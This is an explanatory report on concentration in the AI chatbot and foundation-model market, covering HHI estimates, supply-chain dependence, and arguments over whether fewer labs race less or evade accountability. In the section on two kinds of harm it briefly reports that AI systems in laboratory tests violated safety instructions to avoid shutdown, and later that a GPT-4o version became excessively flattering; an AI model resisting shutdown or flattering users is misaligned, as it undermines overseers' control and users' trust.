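# Market Concentration in AI Chatbots and Its Effects on Safety and Public Accountability

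## What concentration in AI means and why it might matter for safety

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a foundation model, a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, from tutoring to writing code. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, estimates that over a billion people use chatbots every week. Very few companies serve these users. OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to a Sensor Tower estimate in Clubic's *Ça y est, Gemini vient de passer le cap du milliard d'utilisateurs* (2026), and Google's Gemini app reached the same mark in August. If one of these companies trains its model carelessly, or its servers go down, or its chief executive wants a particular answer to a political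 question, it affects a noticeable share of the world's adults.

Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms hold most of it. People disagree about whether concentration makes serious harm from AI more or less likely. Some people who worry about AI fear that there are too many rival developers, and others fear that there are too few.

### The layers and the firms

Chatbots are the visible end of the AI supply chain, a stack of markets in which each layer depends on the ones before it.

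| Layer | What firms there do | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Build the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML |
| Chip manufacture | Make the most advanced chips | TSMC |
| Chip design | Design the processors that train and run AI models | Nvidia |
| Cloud computing | Rent out data centres full of those chips | Amazon |
| Foundation models | Train the models | Anthropic |
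| Chatbots | Put a model in front of the public | Google, with Gemini |

By the panel's figures, the first three firms in the table each hold 80% or more of their global market. Some companies work in several layers at once, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, rents out cloud computing, trains its own models and builds them into its search engine.

The chatbots themselves fall into two groups. Gemini belongs to Google, Copilot to Microsoft, and Meta has an assistant of its own; these companies are part of Big Tech, the handful of largest established technology firms. ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI and Claude to Anthropic, both of which began as startups. (China has its own large chatbot companies, with their own hundreds of millions of users.)

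Counting four or five leading labs probably overstates the number of independent decision-makers, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend on Big Tech for money and computing. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic committed to build and run its models on Amazon's cloud and chips, and to give Amazon's engineers privileged access to the models. Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI was similar. Von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, called these deals an insurance policy that lets the tech giants keep their position even if their own AI efforts fail. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but the terms he describes are not in doubt. By August 2026, according to Clubic, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a US stock market listing and OpenAI was preparing to do the same.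 Selling shares to the public could reduce their dependence on Big Tech's money, but they would still need enormous amounts of computing.

### Concentration, market power and monopoly

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. If one chatbot answered 90% of a country's queries and a single rival answered the rest, the HHI would be 90² + 10², or 8,200. That is far above 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

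A firm can have a large market share but little market power, meaning the ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing customers. Suppose the leading chatbot company starts charging for a free service or lets its answers get worse. If a rival is just as good and easy to switch to, most users will leave, so the leader had little market power despite its large share. But if people's files, phones and work accounts all tie them to the leader, they will stay even if they are unhappy, and the leader has a lot of market power. A monopoly is the extreme case of concentration, where one firm has the whole market and the HHI is 10,000.

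The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, includes the effects of market concentration in its definition of the term, which ends with "leading to reduced competition and increased control over pricing and innovation". Economists warn against combining the two. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviews their objections, including Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become concentrated because the better firms are winning. Akimitsu argues that this objection is weaker for chip-making machines and advanced chip packaging, where buyers have almost no alternatives. He measures an HHI near 1,150 for the use of leading models and 10,000 for the most advanced chip-making machines. Measured by user counts, the chatbot market appears considerably more concentrated than his figure for models. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share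 falls below 50% for first time*, reported that ChatGPT's share did not fall below half until June 2026.

For safety, it matters a great deal whether a lab's large market share is also secure. A lab with half the market has a strong reason to hurry if it could lose that share within a year. A market with few firms can still be contestable, meaning that newcomers can enter and take customers from the leader, and those few firms may race as hard as many would. A lab whose customers cannot leave has time to be careful, but it can also be careless without losing them.

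### Two kinds of harm

People who argue about concentration and safety often have different harms in mind. One is societal risk, meaning wide but lesser harm, such as a failure across a whole sector, a loss of accountability or distorted politics. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure as a way for AI to threaten the financial system. If many banks use one model and it breaks, they all have the same problem at once. That would be expensive and frightening, but the banks would very probably recover.

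Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power, all of which rule out recovery. The UN panel reports that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

The same change in the market can reduce one risk and increase another. If four labs merged into one, perhaps nobody would rush out a dangerous model to beat a competitor, but every bank and hospital that relied on any of the four would then rely on the same company. The effect on catastrophic risk alone can also be mixed, because a merger that made a reckless release less likely could make a seizure of power easier.

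Which side someone takes therefore depends heavily on how likely they think each harm is. Von Thun wrote in 2023 that AI companies could use "far-off, improbable risks such as planetary extinction" to distract regulators from their market power. Companies could do that, but much of his argument depended on those risks being improbable, and that is harder to assume after the laboratory results the panel describes.

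### The case for fewer firms and the case against

A lab might want to spend three more months testing a model. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that such a delay risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. The competitor faces the same choice, so both labs race, meaning they move faster than they would if they decided together. The winner collects the profits from speed, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the labs.

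With fewer rivals, a lab loses less by waiting. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, add that concentration may lead producers to take more account of the accidents and misuse their own models could cause. Concentration should also make it easier to agree on a common limit on the speed of development, because every lab has to accept the limit and four labs are easier to persuade than forty. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, leaders at other American AI firms, soon voiced support. Such quick support seems unlikely in an industry with fifty serious competitors. Government inspectors would also have fewer labs to inspect.

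*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms with no government and a possible disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if their capabilities are not too far above what safety work can handle, but beyond that point both race. So reducing the field to two firms does not guarantee caution, and may fail to produce it when capabilities are far ahead of safety work and caution matters most.

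*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project, led by the United States and its allies, that would eventually take over most or all of the largest training runs. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

The case against fewer firms is that the remaining companies would have less reason to be careful. Customers with no alternative cannot punish a company for unsafe products by leaving. If hospitals and banks depend on a company, its managers may expect the government to rescue it from its mistakes and so take more risks, though the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes the evidence for this effect as mixed. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, so a regulator may have to rely on the firm it is inspecting to explain what it finds. The firm can also spend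 its profits on influencing the rules.

Control of the most capable AI, unlike control of a dominant bread company, might help someone run a country, because the AI can persuade people, watch them and do their work. The UN panel warns that a concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". On this view, a single careful lab is safe only as long as its leaders stay careful and decent, and nobody outside has the means to correct them if they don't.

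These two arguments are compatible, because the first concerns how labs treat one another and the second concerns how they treat everyone else. Vipra and Korinek accept much of both. They expect the market for the most capable models to move towards monopoly, and they want antitrust authorities to keep it open to newcomers while regulators hold the leading producers to standards of safety and quality, much as they do water and power companies.

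The main disagreement is over whether fewer firms would race less and whether governments could control a very large one. Merging every American lab would not change the rivalry with China, and the panel attributes the danger of a race to the bottom to competition between countries as well as companies. One huge lab is easier to find than ten small ones but probably harder to overrule. There is little direct evidence on either question. When the 2025 report came out, the panel knew of no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and it relied on economic theory and on other industries, such as early airlines that cut corners on safety to keep fares low.

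### How official reports have treated the question

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), already had a section on market concentration and "single points of failure", meaning parts whose failure brings down the whole system. One example was an attack that overloads a widely used AI service and disrupts the public infrastructure that runs on it.

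The full report of January 2025 kept the section and expanded it. It covered the cost of entry, which was then hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, the advantage that big firms get from their users' data, and the prospect of a few companies dominating decisions about how society develops and uses AI. The report acknowledged that there was no established method for predicting how a failure in one model would spread. It also noted that if policymakers help a small firm grow, a dominant firm may buy it.

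The February 2026 edition no longer has that section. Its chapter on systemic risks has two parts, one on labour markets and one on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of 2025 topics that fall outside the new scope, but does not mention concentration. The foreword, by Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, nonetheless lists "concentration of power" among the subjects the report reviews.

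Parts of the old section remain in a discussion of why AI risks are hard to manage. That discussion describes competition between labs as a market failure, reliance on a small number of models as a problem of institutional design and coordination, and the cost of training as an obstacle to outside scrutiny. It has no counterpart to the 2025 passages on companies too important to fail and on a few companies dominating decisions. The report therefore still clearly covers the dangers of racing and shared failure, but it mostly drops the danger of unaccountable private power.

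This was probably a division of labour more than a change of mind. Bengio and colleagues present their edition as a complement to the UN panel's work, and the panel's first report, in July 2026, has a section on concentration that covers regulatory capture and lack of accountability, among other concerns. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, credits the panel with addressing the issue more directly than earlier UN documents, but criticises it for not recommending anything that would redistribute control. That criticism is a little unfair, since the panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy. His better point is that the panel also promotes the rapid spread of AI to poorer countries, which would bring more customers to the same few companies.

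Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the UN panel. Interviewed for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) at the launch of the report's February edition, he said that the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies, or to help politicians hold on to power, gets less attention than it deserves. By the summer he was making a stronger claim, that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate how fast AI develops and in what direction (ITU, *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*).

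## How large the leading chatbots' shares are

Companies' 2026 estimates of ChatGPT's market share range from about 38% to 81%, mostly because some count people while others count website visits or app sessions. On nearly every measure, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which measures concentration, is well above 1,800. ChatGPT's lead has shrunk a lot since December 2024 on the two measures that go back that far.

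### Working out the index

Written as a formula, with s for each firm's percentage share, the index is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares makes large firms count much more than small ones. One firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add only 400 in total. The 1,800 threshold comes from the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023. The agencies classify a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so an HHI of 1,800 corresponds to five or six equal firms.

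Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) comes from a company that sells data on apps and websites, and it estimates how many people use each chatbot in a month. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, printed the eight largest shares for May 2026, which cover 25 national markets. ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3%, Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) 3.3%, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 3.2%, the search assistant Perplexity 2.8%, Meta AI 2.5% and Microsoft's Copilot 1.6%. In the same order, the squares are:

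2,153 + 767 + 106 + 11 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 3 = 3,064

The market's HHI is roughly what 3.3 equal firms would produce. The eight shares add up to 97.8%, and the missing 2.2% could add at most five points, so the omitted chatbots barely affect the result. ChatGPT's share accounts for most of the HHI. Any firm with more than about 42% of a market pushes the HHI above 1,800, however many rivals it has.

The guidelines also treat a merger as presumptively harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If OpenAI bought Perplexity, the index would rise by 2 × 46.4 × 2.8, or about 260 points. On these figures, OpenAI would exceed the 100-point threshold by buying any chatbot with more than about 1.1% of users.

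In December 2024 ChatGPT had 65.3% of users and Gemini 18.2%, which together contribute 4,595 points to the HHI. Business Standard does not break down the other 16.5%, but the HHI would have been at most 4,868, even if one chatbot had held all of it. The index therefore fell by between 1,500 and 1,800 points over the next seventeen months, from the equivalent of about two equal-sized firms to a little over three. ChatGPT's share fell below 50% in March 2026, and Hale reported this in June, when Sensor Tower published the figure.

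ChatGPT lost share in early 2026 even though its users rose from 1.05 billion in December 2025 to 1.11 billion in May 2026. Claude's users rose from 60 million to 245 million over the same period. Gemini added 129 million users, but its share barely changed from about 27% in December (its users divided by Sensor Tower's implied total). Nearly all of ChatGPT's lost share therefore corresponds to Claude's gain, and Gemini had made most of its gains by the end of 2025.

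### Users, visits and sessions

Sensor Tower counts a person once even if they open ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop. This is a sensible way to measure how many people a chatbot reaches, but it gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a month and someone who uses the chatbot for work all day.

Similarweb, another data company, estimates visits to the chatbots' websites instead. The Similarweb figures in PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share* (2026) give an HHI of about 3,630 for May 2026, the same month as Sensor Tower's figures. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's monthly digest of Similarweb data, covers October. ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits to the seven largest chatbot sites that month, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, with DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot sharing the rest,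 which gives an HHI of 3,968.

The highest estimate of ChatGPT's share comes from Graphite, also a marketing agency, which combines website visits with sessions in mobile apps. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, lists Graphite's shares for July to September 2026: ChatGPT 81.4%, Claude 6.8%, Gemini 5%, DeepSeek 4%, Grok 1.9% and Perplexity 0.9%. These shares give an HHI of about 6,720. The lowest estimate comes from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps. In its monthly brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT had 38.1% of Americans' daily use of chatbot apps in April, counting each person once per app per day.

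| What is counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily app users, US | April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% | at least 2,250 | 4.4 or fewer |
| Monthly users, app and web, 25 markets | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,064 | 3.3 |
| Website visits, worldwide | May 2026 | 52.7% | 27.3% | 8.9% | 3,631 | 2.8 |
| Website visits, worldwide | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,968 | 2.5 |
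| Website visits and app sessions, worldwide | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 6,718 | 1.5 |

Part of the disagreement is real, because ChatGPT's users spend more time on it. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary on Sensor Tower's own site, puts ChatGPT at about 215 minutes per user per month, Claude at 120 and Gemini at 100. Multiplying those minutes by the May user counts gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spend with the three chatbots, though it has only 55% of their combined users. This estimate is rough, since the minutes and the users may not cover quite the same people, but it explains much of why ChatGPT's share is higher in counts of activity than in counts of people.

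EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of September's 76 billion sessions. That is slightly under 81%, and there is reason to doubt Graphite's estimate. If Gemini had 5% of the total, it had 3.8 billion sessions. Its website alone drew about 2.6 billion visits that month, according to Momentic, which leaves roughly 1.2 billion sessions for its app. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 950 million monthly users of the app in July, so each would have averaged about one and a quarter sessions a month. That is very hard to believe when Sensor Tower finds that people spend 100 minutes a month in the app. Most likely, the majority of Gemini's mobile use happens where Graphite's method does not count it, such as inside Android itself. ChatGPT's true share of activity is perhaps nearer 70% than 80%, but nobody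 outside these companies has the logs needed to check.

Counts of website visits have the opposite weakness, because they leave out apps. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD's AI team, notes that Similarweb's figures also miss people who use AI inside other software, and that Similarweb bases its estimates partly on the browsing of a volunteer panel. Even perfect visit counts would show little about how much work each visit involves. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that a model may process far more text than before in the same number of sessions, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers.

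Statcounter, whose chatbot shares journalists often quote, records which chatbot sent a visitor to the websites that use its software, not how many people use each chatbot. In October 2026 ChatGPT changed the way it opens links, and those websites could no longer see that visitors had come from it. Its share in Statcounter's figures fell from about 80% in September to 51% in October and under 5% in November, according to IT之家's *ChatGPT 调整外部链接打开方式引发乌龙* (2026). An HHI calculated from the November figures would have suggested that a near-monopoly had collapsed in eight weeks. Statcounter confirmed that ChatGPT had not lost those users.

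### Is the market still becoming less concentrated?

Tracking shares over time with one method, even a flawed one, is safer than comparing results from different methods. Momentic gives the shares of the same seven websites at intervals since early 2025. The HHI calculated from those shares fell from about 6,350 in May 2025 to 5,580 in October, 4,740 in January 2026 and 3,840 in April. It then stopped falling, and was 3,920 in July and 3,970 in October.

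Concentration rose because ChatGPT recovered some of its share over the summer, while Gemini lost share for four consecutive months after June. Claude made the biggest gain in October, when its visits grew 24%, though it still had fewer than half as many as Gemini. Sensor Tower's figures are from May, ChatGPT's lowest month on the web, so their concentration score of 3,064 may also be close to a low point.

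Web visits also exaggerate how far the market has opened since 2024. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in* gives Similarweb's figures for December 2024, when ChatGPT had 87.2% of visits and Gemini 5.4%. The HHI based on those visits was at least 7,630, while the HHI based on Sensor Tower's data was then 4,600 to 4,870. Both indices have since fallen a long way, but the web index started much higher.

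### People who use several chatbots

Chatbots' shares of users can overlap, so one firm's gain isn't necessarily another's loss. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *New Data* that, according to Apptopia, 20% of chatbot users had at least two of the apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% at the end of 2023.

Sensor Tower's shares appear to count a person once for each chatbot they use, so ChatGPT's share can fall even if it loses no users. If 100 people all use ChatGPT and 20 of them also install Gemini, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 83%, or 100 of the 120 users counted. Dividing ChatGPT's 1.11 billion users by its 46.4% share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, and the same division for Gemini and for Claude gives the same total, so the total is the sum of every chatbot's users. BOND, an investment firm that used earlier Sensor Tower data on app users in 2025, warned its readers about this double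 counting. If a fifth of people use two chatbots and the rest use one, the 2.4 billion shrinks to about 2 billion people, and ChatGPT reaches around 56% of them.

Some people use more than one AI assistant, so ChatGPT's share is larger among users than in the assistants' combined audiences. Comscore's *AI Assistants Head Into 2026 on a High Note* (2026) reports that 54.3 million people in the United States visited an AI assistant on a mobile device in December 2025, while the audiences of the four largest assistants add up to 62.6 million. ChatGPT's 34.5 million visitors were 64% of the people but about 55% of the four audiences combined. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated that about one in five AI users worldwide did not use ChatGPT in a given month in autumn 2025, which would put its reach near 80%.

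It is unclear whether the use of several chatbots is still growing. Apptopia reported in July 2026 that 86% of people use just one, which would leave 14% using several. That may be a narrower measure than the earlier 20%, so it is weak evidence of a decline. Using several is common among specialists. In a member survey by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, 84% of respondents used ChatGPT, 66% Gemini, 42% Claude and 38% Perplexity, an average of at least 2.3 chatbots each.

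People who use two chatbots can quickly leave a careless one, which gives the leader a reason to behave well that the HHI does not capture. But these overlaps also mean that a fault in ChatGPT, or a political slant in its answers, would reach many more people than its share suggests. For assessing the risk of shared failures or influence over public opinion, reach is therefore a more useful measure than share.

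### Business customers and developers

The figures so far mostly cover people chatting. Companies also pay for AI, and programmers build it into other products, often through a direct connection rather than a chatbot's website or app.

The ranking is different among businesses. Okta, which sells software for logging in to work applications, found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users in April. Okta sees only its own customers, and it has a commercial interest in showing that companies are adopting many new AI tools that need secure logins. But it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, so the order is more credible than the exact size of the market. Okta also found that established software companies still handled most of the total volume. Its account numbers cannot be used to calculate an HHI, because one company can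 hold accounts with both labs.

Chatbots' shares of revenue also differ from their shares of users. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), an analysis of Sensor Tower data by the consultancy Charles River Associates, compared the main assistants in December 2025 by share of daily users and by revenue per user per day, and found the three leaders in very different positions. Revenue per user can also change quickly. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's rose on American mobile devices from under $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026.

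The OECD team found that people who use Claude also tend to visit GitHub and Stack Overflow, two sites for programmers, while ChatGPT's users tend to visit YouTube and Instagram. A chatbot with a tenth of the world's users may therefore be the one a bank's software team relies on. Akimitsu's much lower HHI of about 1,150 measures concentration in the use of models, which is closer to this business market than to the consumer one. A regulator worried about many companies failing at once would need shares of business use by industry, for which public figures are most limited.

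### Chatbots that the figures leave out

Meta AI is built into apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and Momentic's web figures omit it because it has no separate website large enough to include. Sensor Tower puts its share at 2.5%. Apptopia left it out of its US rankings until the summer of 2026, but by August ranked it second among US chatbot apps, with 17.7% of daily users, ahead of Gemini (17.2%) and Claude (14.4%).

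Those three shares add only 816 points to the HHI. ChatGPT, which still ranked first, would need a share of about 31% to bring the index to 1,800, the threshold for high concentration, without counting any other chatbots. It had 38.1% in April, before Apptopia included Meta AI in the list, and adding a large rival would have lowered that share. Measured by daily app use in the United States, the chatbot market may therefore be only just above the threshold. Daily user counts favor Meta AI, however, because its users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app in July, compared with 22 for ChatGPT's, according to Apptopia. By August, Meta AI's churn rate, the share of users who stop using the app, had reached 53%.

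Website visit counts also leave out use of the assistants built into Microsoft's and Google's products. Most Copilot use happens inside Windows, Microsoft's browser and its office software, so its 0.7% share of website visits is almost useless as a measure of its reach.

Sensor Tower's world shares leave out almost all of China. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, using Sensor Tower data, reports that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, had more monthly iPhone users than Gemini worldwide in the first five months of 2026. About 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, and as many as 126 million are not, most of them presumably on iPhones. All the chatbots outside Sensor Tower's top eight have a combined share of 2.2%, or about 53 million users. That is too few to include Doubao, so the world shares almost certainly exclude it.

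Among the seven chatbots that Momentic follows, DeepSeek has 73.2% of visits from China, but the agency notes that Doubao and other Chinese assistants it does not track are larger there, so the figure does not show a DeepSeek monopoly. China is better treated as a separate market than included in one global HHI, because OpenAI does not offer the ChatGPT app there and a user in Shanghai who dislikes Doubao cannot simply switch to it. These figures are not good enough to calculate an HHI for China.

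Concentration also varies among countries where the American chatbots do compete. Based on Momentic's September figures for website visits, the HHI is about 5,030 in the United Kingdom, where ChatGPT has 68.2% of visits, and about 3,960 in Italy, where Gemini leads ChatGPT by 44.8% to 43.5%. British and Italian regulators could reasonably disagree about whether a single company dominates.

### Whether users could leave and rivals could enter

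Market share measures only which chatbots people chose last month. The best evidence of what they would do if a chatbot got worse comes from times when many of them had a reason to leave.

In early 2026, OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War. In the week of 9 to 15 March, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the app's usual rate. Claude, whose maker had declined a partnership with the Pentagon, had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. Many people evidently could leave, and did so on principle rather than over price or quality. ChatGPT's monthly churn also rose from 12.7% in January to 14.5% in April, as it introduced advertisements. That rise was modest, and ChatGPT led on downloads again from 6 March, so most users put up with both the advertisements and the agreement.

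Apptopia's American figures changed even faster. Claude went from 1.3% of daily app users in December 2025 to 16.6% in July, then slipped in August. Copilot lost 84% of its daily users between March and July, before Microsoft merged the app into its business version. These changes mostly come from people deleting a free app, though. A hospital that has connected its records to one company's model would have much more to undo, and consumer market shares don't measure how much more.

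Entry is harder to judge, because most of the movement has been among companies that were already large or very well funded. Google and Anthropic made the big gains in web visits. Perplexity, a much smaller company, lost 60% of its visits in the year to October 2026. DeepSeek had 12.1% of visits in February 2025, just after its launch spike, but has had around 3% to 4% since August 2025. Kimi, another Chinese chatbot, briefly passed Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Copilot in daily US downloads in the summer of 2026 before its numbers fell. Newcomers can evidently get a burst of attention, but keeping users requires a model that remains among the best, and market share doesn't measure the cost of that.

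## Why building AI models favours a few large firms

Most of the cost of a leading model is the same whether ten thousand people use it or a billion, so the companies with the most users can most easily afford to build one. But a rival can often imitate a finished model for much less than it cost to develop. As a result, three or four labs have led since 2023, with a larger group with cheaper models some months behind them.

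### Fixed costs and the cost of an answer

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a foundation model into three parts. Pre-training creates the model from huge amounts of text, and the developer pays for it once. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job, and the developer pays once per job. Inference is the work of answering questions, and its total cost rises with each one. Economists call pre-training and fine-tuning fixed costs, because they don't depend on the number of users, and inference a variable cost.

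Here is an invented example of two firms with equally good models.

| Invented figures | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 million | 50 million |
| Cost of developing the model | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Development cost per user | $5 | $40 |
| Cost of answering one user for a year | $10 | $10 |
| Total cost per user | $15 | $50 |

If both firms charge $20 a year, A makes a $2 billion profit and B loses $1.5 billion. A could then spend $4 billion on its next model and still break even at the same price. If B spent the same, its cost per user would be $90, only because it has fewer customers to spread the spending over.

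A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at a lower total cost than two or more firms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, write the condition as C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a quantity and Q is the sum of Q₁ and Q₂. In the example, one firm could serve all 450 million users for $6.5 billion, while firms A and B together spend $8.5 billion. The extra $2 billion is the cost of developing a second model.

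How much that duplication matters depends on its size relative to other costs. If answering each user cost $100 a year instead of $10, the second model would add only about 4% to the total cost. Goldstein and Salib rely mainly on this kind of comparison to argue that the fixed cost is too small to keep rivals out. They put GPT-5's training at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of answering ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at over $13 billion.

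Their $1 billion leaves out most of the fixed cost. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research and producing artificial training data. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing to serve customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. Some of that internal use isn't development, but the fixed computing cost is still probably about twice the variable cost, before counting salaries. The economies of scale are therefore large, but Anthropic's revenue over the same six months was $16.29 billion, so the market can support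 more than one company with costs like these.

### Scope, talent and data

Economies of scope are savings from making several products together. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so a lab that builds a general model can spread the cost of training over all three. A firm that wants only a travel assistant must train its own model for that purpose or rent someone else's. Vipra and Korinek saw "some" economies of scope in 2023, and by 2024 they expected very large ones.

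Few people can build these models. They tend to join firms that have the chips and already employ others like them, so a newcomer usually has to hire them away from a leading lab at a premium. An older Epoch AI estimate put research staff at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so paying that premium is expensive. Some startups stopped trying to compete. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of leading models was a major reason for all three deals.

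User data may help the leaders too. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a cycle that strengthens the largest platforms, in which more users produce more conversations, the developer trains on them, and the better model attracts more users. This cycle is probably weaker than it sounds. Korinek and Vipra say user data isn't the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which a lagging firm can gain more than the leader if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before.

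Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to repeat whatever led to correct ones. Maths problems, for example, can be used for this without any customer data. They add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Their argument is weaker for work without checkable answers. They concede that a model learning an electrician's job might have to learn by directing real people, though they doubt that the amount of such data would be the limiting factor. Plenty of office work is also hard to check automatically, so the data loop could get stronger as labs sell more AI to businesses.

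Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop". If a lab's private models are better than its rivals' at programming and research, it will build the next model faster, and the one after that faster still. Unlike the advantage from user data, this one need not have diminishing returns, unless further progress gets harder as quickly as the models get better. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not manage this.

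### From one leader to sixteen labs

A market tips when one firm's lead starts to reinforce itself and its rivals fall away. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered and most lost money for years, until only one or a few survived and began to collect monopoly profits.

In September 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader, Vipra and Korinek saw a "strong tendency" towards natural monopoly among the most capable AI models. In the spring 2024 version of their paper, they softened this to a tendency towards concentration. In November 2024 they reported fierce competition. Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two models' answers. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI's best model would beat the fourth-ranked lab's in only about 58% of comparisons.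 OpenAI had also cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months.

Prices barely covered the cost of answering. The two economists compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer.

A price war can be the start of a natural monopoly, even if it looks good for competition. Goldstein and Salib give the example of two ping-pong ball factories, each big enough to supply the whole world. They would cut prices until neither could recover its construction costs, and eventually one would close. Korinek and Vipra still had this concern in 2024, because as leading models get more expensive to build, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. The market is also growing, though, and they did not predict whether it would grow faster than those costs.

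The model that the sixteen labs had surpassed was also 20 months old. The leading firms have hardly changed. Korinek and Vipra's top four in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and Goldstein and Salib listed the same four in 2026, with a "maybe" next to xAI. xAI, which had been the best evidence that the market was open, is now called SpaceXAI and has agreed to rent its rival Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity, Tom's Hardware reports.

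Prices are no longer close to variable cost, at least at Anthropic. In the first half of 2025, the company kept about 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. A year later it kept about 85 cents, or 66 cents after partners' fees and marketing. Meanwhile, the quality-adjusted index of model prices in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, so Anthropic's cost per answer must have fallen faster than its prices.

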